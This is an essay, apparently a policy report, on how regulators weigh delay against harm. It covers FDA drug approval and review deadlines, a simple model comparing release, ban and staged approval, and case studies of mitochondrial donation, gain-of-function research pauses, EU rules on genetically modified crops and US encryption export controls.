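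Critics objected more to how the FDA made the decision than to its content. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the other factors in the article reasonable but wanted a fuller policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether anyone had consulted the agency's staff, companies or patients. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the FDA's drug centre, said the change and the way the agency announced it contributed to his departure in 2025.

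### Fees, staff and unwritten rules

Companies pay for much of the FDA's drug review through fees, under a 1992 law that Congress renews every five years. The fee for a typical new drug application is now more than $4 million, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. The fees ended long delays caused by a shortage of reviewers, but they also give companies a say in how the agency works. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA must regularly account for its budget to the firms whose products it judges, and calls this a significant weakening of the agency's power.

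The deadlines may also affect decisions. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, reviewers under pressure may be approving drugs that they would otherwise have examined for longer.

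The FDA has lost many of its staff since early 2025. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, said in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that 3,500 jobs had been cut. Hiring has resumed, but the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

Makary also created vouchers that promised much faster reviews to companies whose drugs served "national priorities". DeGette objected that the programme had no criteria set in advance. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner after Makary resigned in May 2026, replied that a voucher did not lower the standard of evidence, but confirmed that the commissioner, or an official the commissioner appointed, made the final choice of drugs. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that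 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by November, none of them since May. The health department says the pilot programme is still running.

In July Diamantas told DeGette that two other articles by Makary and Prasad, on cancer cell therapies and on treatments for very rare diseases, were not agency policy. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) doesn't mention the one-trial article among them. The FDA had issued a formal draft on the rare-disease approach in February, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), so it was still considering the approach even though it had disowned the article. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, still treated the one-trial standard as current on 3 December.

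This uncertainty damages an approval system. In 1973 a commenter on the supersonic rule warned that nobody would finance an aircraft without knowing whether it would be allowed to fly. A drug company faces the same problem if it must spend up to $150 million on a trial without knowing whether the FDA will want a second. The 1962 system works partly because companies can find out in advance what evidence will count, which depends on officials writing the standard down and keeping to it.

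Such stability may take time to return. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, and Diamantas is leaving. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

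## Weighing delay against harm prevented

A drug regulator can make a false approval, which lets a harmful or useless drug onto the market, or a false rejection, which keeps out or delays a good one. Demanding more evidence reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Officials have more reason to fear false approvals, because journalists can find the victims. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, describes people who die for want of a good drug as lying in an "invisible graveyard". Since the 1970s researchers have tried to estimate how many people each kind of mistake harms.

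### New drugs after 1962

In an influential 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to weigh delay against harm prevented under the 1962 law that required companies to prove that a drug worked. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) explains that he used market trends to estimate that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law, whereas only 16 a year did. The number of new American drugs also fell by 54 percent relative to new British ones.

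Losing useless drugs would not have harmed patients, but Peltzman found few signs that the law had kept out those drugs in particular. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it, and new drugs in general held their sales no better once the FDA was checking that they worked. He concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

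The estimate of 41 uses the 1950s as its baseline, but those years may have been a boom that would have ended anyway. The British comparison partly addresses this problem, since companies in both countries drew on the same science. But Britain had begun its own safety reviews after thalidomide, so the comparison measures only the extra effect of American rules. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure.

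A more serious problem is that Peltzman used sales to judge quality. The FDA's review of older drugs showed that products with no good evidence behind them can sell for years, so steady sales don't show that a drug works. This objection doesn't cast doubt on the drop in new drugs, but it makes the value of the missing ones much less certain.

By the mid-1970s critics were calling the slowdown a "drug lag". A 1985 Cato Institute article reports that developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and that development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. Critics also pointed out that Europeans often got new drugs first. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy review, uses such comparisons to argue that the FDA does more harm than good.

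Getting drugs first both helped and harmed British patients. British doctors began prescribing practolol, a heart drug, in 1970, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s after it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. The FDA never approved it. But Americans waited years longer than the British for a safer drug of the same type to treat high blood pressure. Measuring the lag in months or in numbers of drugs cannot show whether Americans gained or lost more from it.

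### What faster review did

In 1992, drug companies began paying the FDA fees that came with review deadlines, and reviews became faster. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) put a money value on patients' earlier access to drugs and converted it into years of life. They estimated a gain equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years, and a loss from unsafe drugs of at most about 56,000. That maximum assumes that faster review caused every safety withdrawal and that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs. In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) similarly estimated gains of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

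The maximum depends on counting the victims correctly, and Vioxx shows how hard that is. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If only one in ten of those patients died and lost ten years of life, Vioxx alone took at least 88,000 years of life, well above the supposed maximum. But a slower review would probably have passed Vioxx too, because the danger became clear only in a long trial with a placebo group. The maximum is too low, but faster review may still have saved more years of life than it took.

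Deadlines also affected individual decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed up the disputed 2008 study of approvals just before deadlines with a larger one, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether deadlines changed when drugs were approved. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and one still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. For ordinary drugs the deadline moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, and the peak in approvals moved with it.

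They then followed 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of later receiving the FDA's strongest safety warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the withdrawal figure rests on a small number of cases. Reviewers might also leave the most doubtful drugs until last, which would produce the same pattern without rushing. But a comparison with drugs approved at the same point in review before deadlines existed gave similar results, which suggests the deadlines were at least partly responsible.

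Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may still do more good than harm overall. Their finding and Philipson's can both be right, since patients may gain from faster review on average even if the drugs approved just before a deadline are worse than the rest. In that case, letting reviewers run late on a doubtful drug would do little harm. The FDA began to relax its adherence to deadlines in 2008.

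Legal deadlines are only part of the cause. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that 18.6 percent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice an even monthly share. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. No law requires these surges. Cohen and colleagues think officials are trying to finish pending work, and they found that drugs approved during the surges caused more adverse effects, including deaths.

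### How strict the test should be

In a standard drug trial, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether the same threshold suits every disease. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, where 1 is death, and scored every drug's side effects at 0.07. They calculated the threshold and trial size that minimise the total expected harm to patients, including those in the trial and those waiting for its result.

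| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best threshold was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and stricter for the other five. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing a good one, while a man with prostate cancer can often live for years with existing treatment. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives best thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

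These results assume that half of the drugs in final trials work. That is reasonable for medicine as a whole, but treatments for the deadliest diseases fail more often. If only one in ten worked, the same formula would put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at about 4 percent instead of 28.

The model also takes the supply of useless drugs as fixed, although a looser threshold would attract more of them. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) examines this problem, assuming that final trials cost $50 million. At a 2.5 percent threshold, a company that knew its drug was useless would gain by testing it only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. At 27.9 percent, approval would have to be worth only about $180 million. Lawsuits and insurers' refusals to pay make testing a useless drug less attractive, and the paper's analysis supports a looser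 threshold in one of the cases it covers. Even so, a regulator who loosened the rule for pancreatic cancer should expect companies to submit worse drugs.

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first approach it suggests keeps the conventional rate of false approvals, as a commentator noted in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), though the guidance could have opened the way for thresholds that vary with the disease. Companies that use Bayesian methods must also do more to justify a trial's design in advance, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

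### Comparing release, a ban and approval

The same reasoning applies beyond medicine. Suppose a new product has a chance *p* of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings a benefit *B*, and if it is harmful, it does harm *H*. A test catches a share *s* of harmful products and passes a share *q* of safe ones. Testing costs *c* and takes time, so a safe product that passes brings only a reduced benefit *b*. The three policies are then worth, on average:

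Release = (1 − p)B − pH

Ban = 0

Approval = (1 − p)qb − p(1 − s)H − c

In the last line, the second term accounts for false approvals, and the first accounts for the losses from false rejection and delay, because *q* is less than 1 and *b* is less than *B*.

Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, a benefit of 100 if safe, and a harm of 2,000 if not. A test costs 5 and passes 90 percent of safe products, and the delay reduces the benefit to 80. Releasing the product without a test is worth 90 − 200 = −110. If the test catches 95 percent of harmful products, staged approval is worth 64.8 − 10 − 5 = 49.8. If it catches only 60 percent, approval is worth 64.8 − 80 − 5 = −20.2, so a ban, which is worth 0, is better. A ban becomes the best policy once the test catches less than about 70 percent of harmful products.

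An approval regime is better than no rule once its test catches about 15 percent of harmful products, but between 15 and 70 percent it is still worse than a ban. Evidence that testing is better than no rule therefore doesn't show that it is better than a ban.

The answer also changes with the size of the harm.

| Harm if the product is harmful | Release | Approval, test catches 95% | Approval, test catches 60% | Best policy |
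|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 58.8 | 51.8 | Release |
| 1,000 | −10 | 54.8 | 19.8 | Approval with either test |
| 2,000 | −110 | 49.8 | −20.2 | Approval with the better test, otherwise a ban |
| 20,000 | −1,910 | −40.2 | −740.2 | Ban |

In the last row, the test would have to catch 97 percent of harmful products for approval to be worthwhile. The greater the possible harm, the better the test must be, even if the harm is no more likely.

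Generic drugs are closer to the first row. They copy medicines that patients have used for years, so reviewers have less to find, mainly manufacturing faults. Yet Mulligan reports that the median approval took 42 months in 2015, against a legal limit of 180 days. A single generic sold for 6 percent less than the brand, but the discount grew to 48 percent when a second generic company entered the market, so patients paid much more because of the delay.

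Pandemic vaccines lose value quickly with delay, so *b* is low. Mulligan estimated that delaying the COVID-19 vaccines by six months would have cost the United States $470 billion in deaths alone. He multiplied 250,000 deaths by 90 percent effectiveness and by $2.1 million per death, about a fifth of the usual figure because most victims were old or ill. Adding the cost of the activities people gave up to avoid infection brought the total to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion. He chose six months as a unit for the calculation, not as an estimate of how long the FDA held the vaccines back.

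Moderna had made the first batch of its Covid-19 vaccine for trials by 7 February 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The trials that showed it worked took up much of that time. The federal government helped pay for mass production before the results were in, and manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses by the end of the year. Early production reduced the harm from waiting without weakening the trials.

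### Harm that cannot be undone

The formula describes a single choice, but someone who waits can choose again later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". Suppose that waiting a year would reveal for certain whether the product above is harmful, but would reduce its benefit from 100 to 80. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, while immediate release is worth −110. Immediate release is better only if people can withdraw a harmful product quickly enough to keep the damage below 180.

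Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep the old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to go back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the initial chance is 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and about 3 percent after 40. The best policy in their model is to begin with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows.

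In their example, half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the gain, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

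The 60-year figure depends heavily on counting damage in the far future nearly as much as damage today. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future gains and losses by 4 percent a year, but growth of 3.8 percent almost cancels the discount. The case for gradual adoption is more robust than the 60-year figure.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" can improve on this, with sectors where potential damage is low free to adopt and the others required to wait until a set date. The regulator needs to know roughly which uses are dangerous, but doesn't need to set a separate tax for each.

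Waiting helps in this model because society learns about the danger whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can learn only by using it, a ban prevents them from learning, and a small trial is better. Releasing the product in the worked example to 1 percent of its users would lose about 1.1 on average. If that revealed whether the product was harmful, a release to everyone else a year later would bring the total to about 70. Drug companies do something similar in Phase 1 trials. But a small trial limits the damage only when harm depends on the number of users. If the harm spreads by itself, a small release may do as much damage as a large one, just as one infected traveller can start an epidemic.

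### Rivals, evasion and lost learning

The formula gives a ban a value of zero, which assumes that the product then does no harm. But a rival abroad may release it anyway. Suppose this happens with probability *r*, and the harm reaches everyone in full while the benefit stays with the rival. The ban is then worth −200*r*, and approval with the better test is worth 49.8 − 190*r*. Release is still worth −110, so it is the best policy only when *r* is above about 0.84. The argument that a ban is futile assumes that *r* is close to 1, but countries can try to lower *r* through treaties with trade limits. For harms that stay with the user, such as most side effects of drugs, the rival's decision hardly matters.

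People may also evade a ban. If a tenth of them still get the product, the ban is worth −11, which is far better than −110. The result is worse when they turn to something more dangerous. In 2010 a harder-to-crush version of the opioid OxyContin replaced the original. Mulligan cites several studies which found that many users moved to heroin and later to illegal fentanyl, neither of which the FDA could control as it did the prescription drug. He judges that the extra deaths far outnumbered any that the change prevented.

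The largest gap in these estimates may be learning. Using a drug reveals benefits nobody predicted, and a drug that never reaches patients can't lead chemists to a better version. Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year would have had successors, whose effects his estimate can't include. Learning can also be a reason for a stricter rule, since companies ran many of their trials only because the FDA demanded them.

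## Technologies that have been under both regimes

Estimating the effects of drug regulation requires guessing what would have happened under a different rule. Three other technologies have been under more than one rule, either in different countries or a few years apart. Britain licenses mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that the United States blocks. American officials paused funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and suspended the work again in 2025. The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops for more than five years, then approved many for import but almost none for its own farmers to grow. Recombinant DNA research also went from a pause to graded permission, but the pause lasted only seven months.

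### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy. They carry 37 genes of their own, which a child inherits only from the mother, and mutations in these genes can cause severe, often fatal disease. Many carriers have a mixture of healthy and faulty copies, so a clinic can test their embryos and choose one with few faulty copies. Testing cannot help a woman whose copies are all faulty.

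In pronuclear transfer, the technique used in Britain, an embryologist fertilises two eggs, one from the mother and one from a healthy donor. The embryologist then takes the parents' chromosomes out of the mother's egg and puts them into the donor's egg in place of its own. The child gets nearly all of its genes from the parents and its mitochondria from the donor. A daughter can pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the technique counts as heritable modification under American law.

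British law banned clinics from implanting genetically altered embryos, but a 2008 amendment let ministers propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. Starting in 2011, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, convened expert panels to review the science. Parliament approved the exception in February 2015. The HFEA asked for one more review before it licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and that clinic still needs separate permission for each patient. It had received 35 permissions by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025).

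Ten years after the vote, the Newcastle team published its results in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*. The clinic offered PGT, the genetic testing of embryos, to women with a lower share of faulty mitochondrial DNA.

| | Pronuclear transfer | Embryo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women treated | 22 | 39 |
| Women who became pregnant | 8 (36%) | 16 (41%) |
| Babies | 8, with one pregnancy continuing | 18 |
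| Faulty share of mitochondrial DNA in babies' blood | Undetectable to 16% | Undetectable to 7%, in the 10 babies with results |

Symptoms usually appear only when the faulty share is well above half, so these levels are reassuring. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, reported that all eight babies were healthy at birth. One later developed a treatable heart-rhythm disorder, and another had an infant epilepsy that went away. Nobody knows whether the procedure played a part in either case.

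The 16 percent figure needs monitoring because it is well above the average for careful transfers, which is less than 2 percent of the mother's mitochondrial DNA according to the review *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*. Faulty copies may therefore sometimes multiply faster than healthy ones as the embryo grows. With only eight children, all still young, researchers cannot yet tell how often this happens or whether it continues with age.

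In the United States, the budget clause on edited embryos has blocked this treatment since December 2015. In February 2016, a National Academies committee advising the FDA concluded that trials could be ethical if doctors at first implanted only male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. The clause prevented the FDA from acting on this advice.

The treatment moved abroad almost at once. John Zhang, a fertility doctor, used a related technique to make an embryo in New York, then implanted it in a Jordanian patient in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016. The FDA warned Zhang in 2017 to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece offered similar procedures to women who were infertile but had no mitochondrial disease, a use that British law does not allow. In one of six children from the Greek trial, the mother's mitochondrial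 DNA had risen again to between 30 and 60 percent of the total. This did no harm because the mother's mitochondria were healthy, but it could have caused disease in a carrier's child.

The clause probably prevented few American births. Gráinne Gorman and colleagues estimated in 2015 that women at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease have about 152 babies a year in Britain and 778 in the United States. If American clinics had started when Newcastle did and treated the same proportion of women, they would have had about 40 births to Britain's eight. These parents could have used donor eggs instead, but the child would not have been genetically related to the mother. The clause may have done more harm by slowing the collection of safety data, which a country with five times as many at-risk births would have produced much faster.

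Britain could change its rule as evidence came in. Ministers had a legal route for lifting the ban, and the HFEA reviewed the science before each step and can refuse the next patient if a child falls ill. Australia legalised the treatment in 2022, and the review of transmission found no other country that had regulated pronuclear transfer. The British system was slow to inform the public, though, and released few details about the children until 2025, partly to protect the families' privacy.

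### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new ability or strengthens an existing one. The dispute concerns the small part of this work that could make a virus deadlier or help it spread between people. In 2012 two teams published experiments showing that altered H5N1 bird flu could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Supporters wanted to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Flu researchers had voluntarily paused such work that January for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

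In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories revived the argument. That October the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily.

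The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, after a biosecurity board and a scientific conference had weighed the risks and benefits. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than three. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects and 10 of them later received exemptions. So almost half of the projects restarted before the pause ended.

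The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process for experiments expected to create or use enhanced pandemic viruses. An agency that wanted to fund such an experiment had to refer it to a panel. The panel asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely. The agency did not have to follow the panel's advice. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH, called the new system "just a way of regularizing the process". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the research, welcomed a formal process but thought a proper review would reject these experiments.

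The panel had received only four referrals by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Researchers modified three of the projects or removed parts of them to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. An earlier GAO report shows that two of the four were bird flu projects dating from 2013 that the 2014 pause had stopped, so the panel saw only two other projects in nearly eight years.

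The NIH decided which proposals to refer, so this number may reflect a narrow interpretation of the definition that let risky work through without review. But an NIH institute also let researchers drop the parts that needed review, and some may have done so to avoid the delay. In that case, the review discouraged experiments that the number doesn't include. GAO found that the health department didn't publish the information outsiders would need to tell these explanations apart.

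A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the government to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The NIH (2025) ended its support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended its support for the rest. The White House missed the 120-day deadline by more than ten months.

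The suspension reached well beyond pandemic viruses. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. Twelve fell under the order's category for making a microbe resistant to treatment. Microbiologists often do this to learn how a drug stops working or to mark the bacteria they have altered. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the NIH had halted methods that laboratories had used safely for more than 40 years.

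The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent panel will review borderline projects, but only to confirm that they fall outside the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy covers every disease-causing microbe, whereas earlier rules relied on lists, so its reach depends heavily on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed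 Reviews*.

The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have set up the panel and issued detailed guidance. The 40 projects were still paused in September. The policy's deadlines were 18 October for the panel and 17 November for the guidance, but it is unclear whether agencies met either.

Both American pauses stopped research that depended on federal grants but could do little about research funded in other ways. In 2016 the government's biosecurity board recommended that oversight cover such work regardless of who funded it. Ten years later, the new policy commits the government only to exploring rules for privately funded work, though universities with federal grants must now report such work. Federal funding did give officials some influence over research abroad. In 2017 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, was waiting for the pause to end so that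 he could resubmit his proposals. Nobody knows how much work moved to other funders, because no federal body is responsible for tracking it.

Experts disagree about how useful the paused research was, so it is unclear what benefits the pauses delayed or prevented. Of eight specialists GAO interviewed, seven agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. The harm avoided is just as uncertain. Seven of the eight could not name any outbreak that had definitely come from this research, while one considered it proven beyond reasonable doubt that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

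The 2014 pause was better designed than the 2025 suspension to let the rules follow the evidence, because it assigned the risk assessment to named bodies and described the steps to a decision. But the pause ended when a policy was adopted, and ending it did not require a finding about the size of the risk. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

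The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998 without ever making the halt a law. Under European rules, a company that wants to sell a modified crop submits a safety file, scientists assess it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a decision to the member governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain.

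The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU answered that it had no moratorium and was handling each application with care. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, or on whether a country may require approval before sale.

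By then the moratorium was over, though nobody had formally begun it or announced its end. The new labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and in May the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn after the governments failed to agree. The five governments had got the labelling rules they asked for, but most of them kept voting against modified crops.

Since then the Commission has approved dozens of modified crops for food and animal feed, mainly maize, soya, cotton and rapeseed. But European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, mostly in Spain. It is an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. In 2010 the Commission approved a potato for cultivation, which the German company BASF had developed to make starch for industry. BASF withdrew it two years later, and a court annulled the approval in 2013.

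Maize 1507, another insect-resistant variety, shows how an application can get stuck. In 2001 its makers applied for permission to grow it in Europe, and the EU's scientists repeatedly gave favourable opinions. In 2013 a European court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to move the application forward. When ministers discussed it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, but that was not enough to reject it under the EU's weighted voting. The Commission could then have approved the maize but never has.

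The same voting deadlock occurs with imports, but the Commission usually approves them, probably because of who would suffer from a refusal. European livestock eat large quantities of imported soya, most of it modified, so farmers would quickly notice a shortage. Few people in Europe depended on growing a new modified maize, and many objected to it.

The activity mostly moved rather than stopped. Farmers in the Americas grow genetically modified crops that are fed to European livestock. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had raised yields by an average of 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. But the gains were larger in developing countries, and insect-resistant maize helps only where the insects it resists are serious pests, so Europe's farmers have probably lost less than these averages suggest. Europe also lost research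 when BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. Monsanto gave up most of its European cultivation applications the following year.

The rules were very slow to follow changes in the science. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that gene-edited plants fell under the 2001 law, although that law predates the technique and some edits are identical to natural mutations. Politicians responded eight years later with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026), which divides edited plants into two categories. Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* (2026) compares them.

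| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic change | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also produce | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Officials verify the category | Full risk assessment and approval |
| Labelling | Seed only | Seed and food, with tracing |
| Can a country forbid cultivation? | No | Yes |

Parliament insisted on keeping plants designed to tolerate weedkillers out of category 1. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 2028, after a two-year transition (Brunton 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). The regulation will exempt many edited plants from the approval system but will not fix that system, so a company that wants Europeans to grow a category 2 plant will still need a decision from the same deadlocked governments.

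### Approval rules that work as bans

The legal form of these rules is a poor guide to how much they allowed.

| Rule | Form | What it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain from 2015 | Approval | 35 patients by July 2025 |
| Mitochondrial donation, United States from 2015 | Approval, with the regulator barred from considering applications | Nothing |
| Gain-of-function research, United States, 2014 to 2017 | Moratorium with exemptions | 10 of 21 projects |
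| Modified crops for import, EU from 2004 | Approval | Dozens |
| Modified crops for cultivation, EU from 2004 | Approval | One potato, later withdrawn |

The American moratorium on virus research allowed a larger share of the activity it covered than the European approval system for growing genetically modified crops did. But a low number of approvals is not enough to show that an approval system is a disguised ban, since a fair regulator would also approve very little if most products failed their tests, as most new drugs do.

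A better test of whether a technology is banned or under staged approval is whether stronger evidence could change the regulator's decision. A drug company can win approval with better data, but an American clinic that applied to offer mitochondrial donation would get no reply from the FDA, however strong its data. In the EU, the makers of maize 1507 supplied the evidence, satisfied the scientific assessors and won in court, but still had no permission to sell seed.

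An applicant is worse off under a disguised ban than under an open one. Under an open ban, a company knows from the start not to spend money on safety studies. Under the European system, companies were invited to pay for studies, and the results then went unused. A disguised ban also hides the real objection. Many European governments opposed modified crops because of their voters, farming traditions or distrust of large seed companies, and safety data could not resolve any of these concerns.

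In 2015 the EU passed a law that let each country act on those objections by forbidding cultivation on grounds such as farm policy or land use, without claiming that a crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and several regions used it. Its supporters hoped that governments with a right to refuse at home would stop blocking approvals for everyone else, but the Commission has not approved any new crop for cultivation since.

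## The conditions that went with success

Most people bound by the civilian rules described so far obeyed them, even when a rule did little good, as with the European halt on growing modified crops. The rules on gas shells and submarines did collapse, but in wartime. A fair comparison also needs a civilian control that failed, such as the American limits on exporting encryption, which the government largely abandoned in January 2000. Barnett and colleagues cite those limits in their case against bans.

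### American export limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an eavesdropper without it can try every possible combination. Each extra bit doubles the number of combinations, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke such a key in eight days in January 1996. He used one $83,000 computer, which would have taken 15 days to try every key. Trying every 56-bit key on the same computer would have taken about 2,700 years.

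American intelligence agencies rely on reading foreign messages, so after the Second World War the government treated encryption equipment as munitions, and companies needed a licence to export it. As intended, the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption and let officials see what companies were developing and influence it. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of software with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind that number and thought it was probably a political compromise.

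Congress never limited the use of encryption inside the United States. But the government could use export rules to influence what Americans bought, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops and offered a weak version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get.

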